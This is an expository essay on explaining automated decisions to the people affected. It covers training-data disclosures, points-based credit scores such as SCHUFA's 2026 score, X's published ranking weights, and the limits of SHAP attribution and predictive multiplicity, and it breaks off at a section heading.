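The usual way to document a dataset is a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed for machine learning. It answers standard questions about why someone created the dataset, what is in it, how they collected it and what others should use it for. Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for developers choosing data for a model. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted the datasheet for ordinary users and tested whether they could understand it.

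Their explanations used questions and answers to describe how developers had collected the data, whom it represented, its recommended uses and its known problems. They first interviewed 17 people about a prototype. All of them liked the idea, although nine had not known that machine learning could be unfair. One of the two machine learning experts in the group worried that listing a dataset's problems would make people complain whether or not the system was fair.

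In the main study, 27 people each read explanations for four imaginary systems. Nine participants had experience with machine learning, eight had a computing or engineering background but no machine learning experience, and ten had neither. The explanations for two systems, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, showed warning signs such as small samples and a poor balance of race and gender. The other two systems, one that assessed university applications and one that identified speakers from recordings, had training data that looked fairly balanced. Participants completed a questionnaire after each explanation and an interview at the end.

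| Measure | Scale | Median with balanced data | Median with warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5 | 4 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data | 1–7 | 6 | 6 |

The differences in trust, fairness and comfort were statistically significant. Technical background did not significantly affect any of the ratings. Four of the nine experts thought the explanations would better suit people with machine learning experience, but no one without that experience said so. Almost all participants found the explanations easy to follow. These results weaken the objection that information about training data is too technical for the public.

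The study can't show how much the explanations themselves changed people's opinions, because Anik and Bunt did not include a group that received no explanation. They also gave the flawed data to one pair of systems and the balanced data to another, so people may have trusted the bail system less partly because they disliked the idea of software recommending bail. The systems were hypothetical, and the researchers measured what people said rather than what they did. Five participants said that simply having an explanation increased their trust, so an organisation might gain some goodwill just by publishing a description of bad data.

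In Anik and Bunt's study, six participants said that information about training data was not enough to judge fairness. Three of them, all experts, wanted to know how the system made its decisions, including which factors it used. Anik and Bunt concluded that explanations of training data could complement explanations of factors, but did not determine which kind people would prioritize.

Later research gives only a partial answer. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* describes interviews with 10 practitioners about methods that trace a model's output to the training examples that influenced it. It reports that end-users are open to such explanations but do not necessarily prioritise them. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) used interviews with six machine learning developers and an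 interactive study with 31 participants to identify tasks in which these methods could help developers. Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, warned that explaining training data can also have negative effects and proposed ways to study them. None of this work tested whether people refused by a real system could use the information to challenge the result.

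### What companies disclose under current rules

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used for training. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, said consumers could use the information to compare competing systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

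The first statements would not help a consumer much with that comparison. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together and lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the scale as trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes its datasets as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary. To explain how the datasets further the system's purpose, as the law requires, Inflection AI cites its mission to build models that combine emotional and raw intelligence.

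PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to describing particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their statements on these early ones, so this approach may spread.

Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague and would force xAI to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data to make a useful evaluation,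 for example by checking whether a model had learned from certain medical data. But he wrote that the case might yet demonstrate "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important consumer decisions.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law. On its case page, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

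The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most material. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders, among others. OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* in July 2026 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. The GPT-6 Astra summary gives types and quantities of training data, and also covers all later releases in that model's lifecycle.

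Voluntary disclosure still leaves gaps in public information about training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, rates developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. In its 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

### Could a refused applicant use any of this?

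Rights holders have the most to gain from these rules, but the disclosures give even them only leads. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on her drawings. The California summary may give her a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An auditor looking for bias would learn less, because none of the twelve topics the law lists covers the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the data. A summary limited to those topics would not have shown the shortage of young people in Rotterdam's records.

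The summaries are almost useless to someone who wants to know why she was refused a loan. A conventional credit-scoring model is neither generative nor general-purpose, so neither law requires its developer to publish one. If a bank did use a general-purpose model to assess applications, she might learn from the summary that the model was trained on websites and licensed text, but not whether her income, her postcode or an old missed payment had counted against her. Other laws require lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

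A detailed description of the scoring model's own training data could help her more. One expert in Anik and Bunt's study imagined being a rejected university applicant from India and learning that only 1% of the training data came from Indians. The applicant could then question whether the model assessed people like him well. A 25-year-old under investigation in Rotterdam could have made the same argument by citing the figure of 52. This is a real ground for challenging a decision, and people who think training data hardly matter to the decision subject underrate it.

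To make this argument, the 25-year-old would still need to know that the model used age. A shortage of young people in the data would not prove that her score was wrong, but it might persuade an official to set the score aside and reassess her case.

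## What do published factors and weights tell the person scored?

The case for disclosing criteria is strongest for a points-based score, because that is the easiest kind of model to publish. The lender picks a few factors, divides each into bands and assigns points to each band. An applicant might get 50 points for account age if her oldest account is two years old, or 150 if it is fifteen years old. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off.

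Once statisticians have derived the points from past borrowers' records, anyone with the table and her own file can calculate her score by hand. She can also see how a change in one factor would affect her score, because the points for each factor do not depend on the others.

### Three main reasons for one refusal

Suppose a bank scores applicants on four factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 445 points. One applicant gets 390. Two of the factors are "recent enquiries", which are requests from other lenders to see her credit file, and "credit use", which is how much of her available credit she has already borrowed. On every factor, more points mean less risk.

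| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 250 | 200 | 170 |
| Account age | 50 | 150 | 90 | 70 |
| Recent enquiries | 40 | 100 | 78 | 75 |
| Credit use | 120 | 200 | 170 | 135 |
| Total | 390 | 700 | 538 | 450 |

The bank now has to send her a letter giving its principal reasons. To find the main one, it subtracts her points on each factor from some standard and looks for the largest gap, so the main reason can change with the standard it picks.

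| Factor | Gap to the maximum | Gap to all applicants | Gap to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 20 | none (10 ahead) |
| Account age | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Recent enquiries | 60 | 38 | 35 |
| Credit use | 80 | 50 | 15 |

Her main problem is account age if her points are compared with the maximum, credit use if they are compared with those of all applicants, and recent enquiries if they are compared with those of the people who just passed. The bank could put any of these at the top of its letter and still report every number accurately. It could also list payment history as a reason or leave it out, since she scored 70 points below the maximum there but higher than the people who just passed.

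American lenders have this choice under Regulation B, a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* names two acceptable ways of choosing reasons. The lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those whose totals were at or slightly above the minimum. Two banks with identical scoring tables could therefore refuse the same woman for different main reasons and both follow the commentary. A longer list helps only a little. With the usual four key factors, or the five that the Federal Reserve Board (2011) allows when enquiries are one of them, this bank could name everything in its table without telling her which factor had mattered most.

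The gap to the maximum shows where she has the most points left to gain, at least in theory. It favours factors with a wide range of points, and it produces a "reason" for almost everyone, because few people have full marks on every factor. A bureau that used it would send key factors even to people with excellent scores, which is the pattern Citron and Pasquale complained about.

Comparing her with all applicants shows her how she is unusual. But the average applicant has 538 points and clears the cut-off by 93, so she could be well below average on a factor and still pass. Applicants who just passed are a better guide to why she failed, because they got their loans with totals close to the minimum. They also give her a realistic target, since matching them on enquiries and account age alone would add 55 points and bring her to exactly 445, the cut-off.

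She may care more about what she can change by the summer. Account age grows only with time, but she could improve her credit use by paying down what she owes. She would need to gain 55 of the 80 points she is missing there, which would put her slightly above the average applicant. With the points table she can work this out herself, whatever reason the bank chose for its letter. This is a strong argument for publishing the weights as well as the principal reasons.

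She could not make all three comparisons from the points table alone, however. It contains the maximum for each factor, but the bank would have to publish the averages separately, because they describe other applicants. Even here, a person who wants to know why she failed when others passed needs some information about other people, but only two columns of averages, which expose nobody's records. Explaining a more complex model also requires a standard of comparison, because feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its factors, has to start from one.

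### When a heavy weight has little influence

In 2016 Stoyanovich and Goodman argued that people can know all of a system's rules and still not understand its results. They called disclosure of the rules "syntactic transparency". Their example is a ranking of 51 computer science departments from csrankings.org, a site that counts publications. They added figures on each department from an assessment by the US National Research Council. The site had published its method and data, so secrecy did not cause the problems they found.

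They imagine scoring the departments on three factors, after putting all three on a common scale:

score = 0.2 × number of faculty + 0.3 × publication count + 0.5 × average GRE score

A head of department who saw only the weights would try to recruit students with higher scores on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, but Stoyanovich and Goodman think this would achieve little. The departments' average GRE scores are so close together that the factor hardly separates them, even though it carries half of the total weight. The number of faculty varies far more and correlates with the publication count, so the formula in effect counts size twice. They conclude that size, the factor with the smallest weight, decides which departments rank highest.

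Their own figures support most of this. Carnegie Mellon, ranked first on the site, has 122 faculty and a GRE average of 791, while Yale, ranked 45th, has 18 faculty and an average of 800. Stoyanovich and Goodman don't say how they would put the factors on a common scale, but one simple way is to divide each value by the highest in its column. Carnegie Mellon then leads Yale by 0.17 on faculty and 0.28 on publications, and Yale leads by less than 0.01 on the GRE. The test scores barely count, as they claim, but publications separate the two departments even more than size does.

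Another common method rescales each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For the twelve departments that Stoyanovich and Goodman print, this makes Yale's nine-point GRE lead worth 0.16, almost as much as Carnegie Mellon's lead in size. So a reader who knows the weights but not the scaling can't tell how much each factor affects the score.

A points table avoids this problem because the points already include the scaling. But a heavily weighted factor can still have little influence. In the loan example, payment history offers the most points, yet it did not distinguish the applicant from people who barely passed.

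Stoyanovich and Goodman also observe that a score reveals little about rank, so a department with a score of 10.5 can't tell much about where it stands, and neither can the woman with a score of 42 in Stoyanovich and Howe's example. Rank matters most when only a limited number of people can be selected. An employer may interview only the top ten candidates, and Rotterdam investigated the welfare recipients with the highest risk scores, so whether one recipient was investigated depended partly on the others' scores. A loan applicant facing a fixed cut-off has less need to know about other applicants, although she would still want to know the cut-off.

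Rank can exaggerate small differences, too. Carnegie Mellon, in first place, scored 18.3, well above second-place MIT's 15, but the departments in fifth and sixth place scored 10.5 and 10.3. Between 16th and 48th place, neighbouring scores usually differ by 0.1 and never by more than 0.3. Someone who sees only the ranks would not know that a few publications could move a department several places.

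Small changes in the weights can also change a ranking substantially. Stoyanovich and Goodman describe a ranking of departments that combines average GRE scores with publications per faculty member. Many departments have nearly the same values on both, and the two factors put them in different orders, so shifting a little weight from one factor to the other would reshuffle the list. Readers cannot discover this from one published set of weights, because someone has to rerun the ranking with slightly different weights to see it.

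To remedy this, they propose disclosing more than the formula. A label for rankings, modelled on food nutrition labels, would give the formula, the factors with the most impact, the differences between the top ten and everyone else, and the places where scores nearly tie. It would leave out how fragile the weights are, because they consider measuring and presenting this an open technical problem. A person or department in the ranking would also get an explanation of its own place, perhaps with an interactive tool like the one Citron and Pasquale proposed. They want the vendor to do this work because it knows the system, while outsiders would have to test the system case by case.

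The department example shows that published weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Stoyanovich and Goodman chose the formula to make that point, and a careful developer might drop a factor on which everyone scores alike. In 2016 it was hard to find a real score that had published weights and covered millions of people, but Germany now has one.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's largest credit bureau and holds data on more than 68 million people. Banks, landlords, phone companies and online shops consult it before they trust someone to pay. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, writes that these replaced about 250 data points, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, writes that they replaced around 100 criteria.

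SCHUFA calls this score the world's first completely transparent one for credit checks. It runs from 100 to 999, and people can calculate it by adding up their points. SCHUFA says this takes no statistical expertise, and that it simplified the criteria to make the calculation possible. People can see their data and score in a free online account.

Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, a guide for consumers, reproduces the points as SCHUFA's website gave them two days after the launch.

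| Criterion | Points | How people earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100–264 | 264 with none; 100 or more with a settled one |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | More points for an older contract |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | More points for an older card |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 0 for up to seven months; 94 for 20 years or more |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | 0 if under a year old; 36 if over two years old, or with no credit line |
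| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 0 for three or more |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 0 for four or more; 99 for none or one |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | 0 for three or more; 66 for none |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | 0 if over six years; 61 if three years or less, or with no loan |
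| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | 0 if open or badly ended; 9 with no loan; 19 if properly repaid |
| Property loan | 0–55 | 55 for a current property loan or a guarantee; otherwise 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 if a bank, for example, has checked the person's identity; otherwise 0 |

The lowest possible points add up to 100 and the highest to 999, the two ends of the scale. The bureau also now counts several enquiries of the same kind within 28 days as one, so someone can compare offers from different banks without losing points for each enquiry.

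A payment disruption is more serious than a late bill. An unpaid debt counts as one only if, among other conditions, the person has ignored at least two written reminders without disputing the debt. SCHUFA gives 100 points once she has paid, 135 a year later and 152 after two years, and it keeps the record for three years. One settled disruption therefore lowers her score by 164 points at first, more than any other criterion can.

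While the debt remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only informs the companies that ask. It also does not score minors or people about whom it has too little data. An enquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but SCHUFA's page on payment disruptions does not list the number of points deducted, so someone in that position could not reproduce her score from that page.

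The points table also lets readers check for the problem that Stoyanovich and Goodman described. Payment disruptions have by far the most weight, but everyone with a clean record gets the same 264 points, so any difference between these people's scores comes from the other 735. Up to 244 of those come from three criteria that give more points as time passes: the age of the oldest bank contract, the age of the oldest credit card and the time at the current address. None of the three looks especially important on its own in the table, but together they are worth almost as much as payment disruptions, and a person who is young or new to the country will tend to score low on all of them. Each may improve the prediction, but nobody can tell from the points whether it does.

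Suppose a woman has always paid her bills and never borrowed. A bank has checked her identity, her bank contract is old enough for full points, and no company has enquired about her in the past year. She has no credit card and moved house four months ago. If people without a card get no points for card age, she loses 81 points there. She loses another 94 for her new address, 55 for having no mortgage and 10 for never having repaid a loan, which leaves her with a score of 759.

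*SCHUFA 2026 update* (Miller) gives the cut-offs for SCHUFA's classes as 642 for "acceptable", 709 for "good" and 776 for the top class. By these cut-offs she is "good", and paying her bills more reliably could not move her into a higher class. She can work this out in a few minutes, which she could not have done under the old system. But the table has no averages, so she can compare herself only with the maximum.

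She also can't tell from her score whether she will get a loan. SCHUFA's classes are only labels, and each lender decides what score it will accept. Jäger points out that banks often apply their own criteria and look at income and spending, which are not among SCHUFA's twelve factors. The factors and weights SCHUFA has published are therefore not a bank's full decision criteria.

Little evidence is available on the score's accuracy. Huertas reports SCHUFA's assurance that tests by its corporate customers confirmed high predictive accuracy, but he gives no figures, such as the share of people in each class who later failed to pay. He also warns that a score with so few criteria may predict less well, and advises lenders to consider whether they need additional data or models.

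SCHUFA reported that 83% of consumers would stay in the same class under the new score, 9% would move up and 8% would move down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". So the new score sorts most people much as the old one did, with far less data. This is some evidence that a score can be simple enough to publish without being crude. It does not show that either score is accurate, because both could make the same mistakes. A person can use the table to check whether SCHUFA added up her points correctly, but not whether people who stay at one address for 20 years are more likely to pay.

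Companies are also moving to the new score gradually. At the launch, about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched, and SCHUFA expected that half would have switched by the end of 2026. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, partly because banks need their supervisor's approval to change. Christine Steffen, of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, told Jäger that people cannot know which score a company is using in the meantime. A customer may calculate her new score correctly and still be turned down because of an old one.

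### What people still complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) documents that some people still found the score opaque or unjustified three months after its launch. For this report of 18 June, vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analysed detailed case descriptions from local advice centres between March and May.

The centres wrote up cases they found especially notable, and vzbv warns that these don't show how common such problems are. vzbv also doesn't report whether the people concerned had opened SCHUFA's free account or seen the points table. The cases show what kinds of complaint persist after the factors and weights are published, but not whether most people find the new score clear.

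Some of the complaints were about missing information. One person in Saxony could not see which factors had changed the rating, or how to improve it. This case is dated 18 March, the day after the launch, so it may reflect early confusion. The points table does show how to improve a rating. Explaining a drop from the old score to the new one is harder, because it requires both formulas, and SCHUFA had kept the old one secret.

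Someone in Hesse had moved up under the old system and "crashed" a day later under the new one. Another person, in Bavaria, had asked SCHUFA specific questions but received only a general explanation, and could not tell whether the old and new values were comparable. They are not comparable, because the old score was a percentage, and as Huertas explains, a former 98.5% does not become 985 points.

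Other people wanted information about their own data. A consumer in Lower Saxony said that SCHUFA had the wrong age for his address, would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and had not told him where the date came from. He could learn from the published table that up to 94 points depended on the date, which made it worth correcting, but he could not use the table to get the record changed. His case supports Leenes's view that people need both the relevant data and the rules, since either alone would have been of little use to him.

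In two further cases, more disclosure might have made no difference, because the people scored had no one who would consider their objections. One wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction and had heard nothing by early May. Another asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct and that no change was possible.

The remaining complaints were about the criteria themselves, which the people complaining often understood quite well. Several objected to losing points for switching banks, electricity suppliers or phone companies to save money. Others objected to companies' enquiries, which customers can't control even if they pay every bill. Someone in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

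One man with more than €300,000 at his disposal and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695, which is only "acceptable" on Miller's figures. The table helps explain such a score, because none of the twelve criteria covers savings or income. It does not make the score seem fair to him, and he may be right that a lender should consider his savings.

A writer from Baden-Württemberg complained that points for an old credit card discriminate against young people and anyone who never needed a card, and asked, "The longer I live on credit, the better?" Readers can test this because SCHUFA has published its points. A person with no instalment loans gets 136 points on the three criteria that concern such loans. If she took out a loan and repaid it properly, she would have 146 about a year later. If she took out three new loans, one with more than six years to run, she would have none. The score does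 favour people who have borrowed a little and repaid it, and it gives 55 points for a mortgage, but it penalises those who keep taking out consumer loans. The complaint about the card is better founded, since a card can add 81 points for its age alone.

A 22-year-old in Saxony argued that the score treats the normal circumstances of youth as signs of risk. SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name are not criteria. None of them is on the list, but the three criteria that reward time are closely tied to age, much like the neutral-looking variables Yoo warned about. SCHUFA also told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, that the score depends on more than the oldest address or bank account, and that it can improve quickly.

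The two-thirds figure shows that young people can get a good score, but without the figure for older people, it doesn't show how much of a disadvantage youth is. It also doesn't show whether the 22-year-old's short history makes him a greater risk. SCHUFA could answer that question with default rates by age.

vzbv notes that SCHUFA has said publicly that it is working on solutions to the switching problem. Part of the difficulty is that data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting a contract indefinitely after it ends. A customer who closes her oldest account could lose the points for its age even after decades as a reliable customer. Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to plan such decisions around their score.

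Publishing more about the formula would not resolve these complaints, because the people who made them want a different formula, or at least a good reason for the present one. But they could hardly have made such precise objections before March 2026, when they did not know what went into the score. The vzbv similarly separates the two problems in its questions for lawmakers. It asks how people can learn what effect a score has on whether they get a loan or a phone contract and, separately, how to prevent characteristics unrelated to payment from putting them at an unfair disadvantage.

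### Scores outside the table

In September 2026 the German news organisations NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also sells assessments that the published table does not cover. According to Hesse's summary of their findings, SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, which they request about 300 times a week, and some large customers can obtain further data from a pool of 40 criteria. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the banking trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, reports that the mortgage score uses different factors and weights and that more special models are to follow. The further data available to some large customers include the number of a person's loans and the size of her loan and leasing commitments.

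SCHUFA denied that it had broken its promise of transparency. It said it had never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new score was replacing six earlier industry scores. That describes the reform fairly, but it fits less well with SCHUFA's statement that individuals and companies now see the same score, which people could easily take to mean that no other score exists.

IT Finanzmagazin, which had welcomed the new score, accepts that banks need more than one model. A bank would be wrong to judge a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. The magazine objects that customers can see one score while banks may be using tools that customers cannot examine. The mortgage score gets 300 requests a week and affects few people compared with the standard score, but their mortgage is probably the largest loan they will ever take out.

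Someone refused a mortgage would have to ask the credit bureau SCHUFA how it weighted the factors in their credit score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 that people can generally demand this kind of detail only once a score has had real consequences for a contract (Hubrig, 2026, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*).

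## Can the deciding factors be recovered from a model without readable weights?

SCHUFA could publish its table because its score is the sum of twelve numbers. Many systems that learn from large amounts of data contain no such table. Their developers can release the code, and even some weights, without revealing which facts decided a particular case.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published the ranking code for its feed several times. The software ranks posts rather than people, but an author whose posts have stopped reaching strangers wants to know why, much as a refused loan applicant does.

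### What Twitter and X published

Twitter first released the code on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained how it worked in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Trained models estimated how likely a user was to like, retweet or reply to a tweet, among other actions. The system multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and ranked the tweets by total, highest first.

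Twitter changed these weights often and stored them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the first file a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter soon replaced that file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today's *X (formerly Twitter) open source algorithm ranking factors* lists other weights, down to 0.005 for watching at least half of a video.

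Narayanan considered the formula the most important part of the release. It showed, for instance, that negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. But Twitter withheld the models that estimated the probabilities, because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could work out why the system had shown a particular tweet to a particular person.

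In January 2026 X published a new system. Its documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, states that the company had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a factor that somebody chose and defined, such as how often a user has replied to an author in the past month. X now uses a transformer instead, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which works from what each user has liked, shared and replied to. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the transformer predicted 15 kinds of action, from liking a post to reporting it.

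With hand-built factors, X could at least have listed what the model looked at. The new model takes a history of actions as input, and any pattern in that history might affect a prediction. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X also withheld the weights this time "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that even X's own engineers were becoming unable to understand the decisions.

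Another researcher told Engadget that the 2023 system counted real likes and replies, whereas the new one predicts them. Narayanan's account contradicts this, since the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. X changed how it made the predictions.

An update in May did not help much. The developer Björn Roberg found that the code referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, but that the part of the program containing them was missing (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, 2026).

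X finally published the weights on 13 August 2026. These are some of them, as given in Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
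| Report | −234 |

Readers divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note saying this was wrong. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012. In this example, the report's weight is 468 times as large, but it has about half the influence on the score. Stoyanovich and Goodman found the same gap between weight and influence in their university rankings.

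JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, also describes several adjustments to the score after the weighted sum. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. If the author and the viewer follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20.

This is far more than X's competitors disclose, and it shows authors that a post that starts a conversation among friends will do well. However, the weights apply to predictions about the viewer, which are inferred attributes. An author can see how X combines these predictions, but not why the model predicted that strangers would mute her.

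Recovering the deciding factors would require the trained model. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said that outsiders could run parts of the system themselves, including the ranker, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov notes that X supplied synthetic data and smaller versions of the model for this purpose. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, lists the ranking model's trained settings among the things X kept back, and a model trained on the synthetic data would learn the habits of invented users. Narayanan had made a similar point about the 2023 release, saying that two models trained by different methods on the same data generally behave more alike than two models trained by one method on different data. This supports the case for disclosing training data.

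Even someone who has a neural network's trained weights cannot read from them which facts decided a case, as they could from a points table. They have to calculate it from the model's behaviour.

### Dividing a score among its factors

Feature attribution is the usual way to recover the deciding factors. The best-known version, SHAP, is based on a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted that method to machine learning, with factors in place of members and the model's output in place of the earnings.

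Imagine revealing an applicant's factors to the model one at a time and noting how much each one changes the predicted risk. The change depends on which factors the model already knows, so the method considers every possible order and takes the average. For factor i among n factors, the credit is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the factors in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when factor i is added. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The credits for all the factors add up to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the risk the model would assign with no information about her.

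Suppose the model starts from a risk of 30 and adds 20 only if an applicant has both a recent missed payment (A) and a short credit history (B). If the model receives A first, A adds nothing and B then adds 20. If it receives B first, the amounts are reversed. Each factor's credit is its average over the two orders, which is 10.

An applicant with both has a risk of 50. If the bank refuses anyone above 35, removing the missed payment would get her the loan, because her risk would fall to 30. From her credits, she might wrongly conclude that it would fall only to 40 and that she would still be refused.

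The mistake isn't always in that direction. A model might add 10 for each factor separately, or it might add 20 if at least one of them is present. The credits for a person with both factors are the same in every case:

| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B | Fall in risk if A alone goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 only if both are present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Adds 10 for each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds 20 if either is present | 10 | 10 | 0 |

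The credits are arithmetically correct in all three rows, and they divide the 20 points fairly. They don't show what would happen if the applicant changed something, although people who receive a list of percentages with their refusal will very likely think they do.

A model usually can't run with half its inputs missing, so to compute v(S), the software fills the gaps with values from other people's records. The credits depend on the choice of those people, just as the main reason for the loan refusal in the points example depended on the comparison group. Filling the gaps can also produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

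Each additional factor doubles the number of sets. Twenty factors give more than a million, so software often uses a sample, although fast exact methods exist for some kinds of model, including decision trees.

### Identical decisions from different weights

The trouble is not confined to neural networks. Suppose a lender's records contain two factors that always have the same value, perhaps because one department copied the column from another. Call them x₁ and x₂. These formulas give every applicant exactly the same score:

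- 10 × x₁ + 0 × x₂
- 0 × x₁ + 10 × x₂
- 5 × x₁ + 5 × x₂
- 30 × x₁ − 20 × x₂

In the first formula x₂ is irrelevant, but in the last a high x₂ counts against the applicant. The formulas produce the same decisions, so no record of past decisions could reveal which one the lender used.

Exact copies are rare, but near-copies are common. Income and postcode may be so closely related in a bank's records that the bank could shift most of the weight from postcode to income with little effect on its decisions, and then truthfully publish a low weight for postcode. Yoo's warning about proxies applies even to a lender that doesn't want to deceive anyone, because the learning procedure may have split the weight between the two more or less by accident.

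The formulas do give different results for a person whose x₁ and x₂ differ. An investigator with access to the model could invent such a person and see what the model outputs, much as the journalists did in Rotterdam when they changed one characteristic at a time. But the more closely two factors are correlated in real life, the more unusual the invented person has to be.

The statistician Leo Breiman described a broader form of the problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a formula, and many of the resulting formulas typically fit the data within 1% of the best one. Each formula implies a different set of important variables. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events.

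Choosing between similarly accurate models can change decisions as well as reasons. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) used records of defendants scored by the commercial risk tool COMPAS to look for simple models that predicted reoffending almost as well as the most accurate one. A model only 1% less accurate could give the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of all the defendants, the prediction depended on which of the competing models the developer chose, so a complete list of the deciding factors would have to include that choice.

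### When explanation methods disagree

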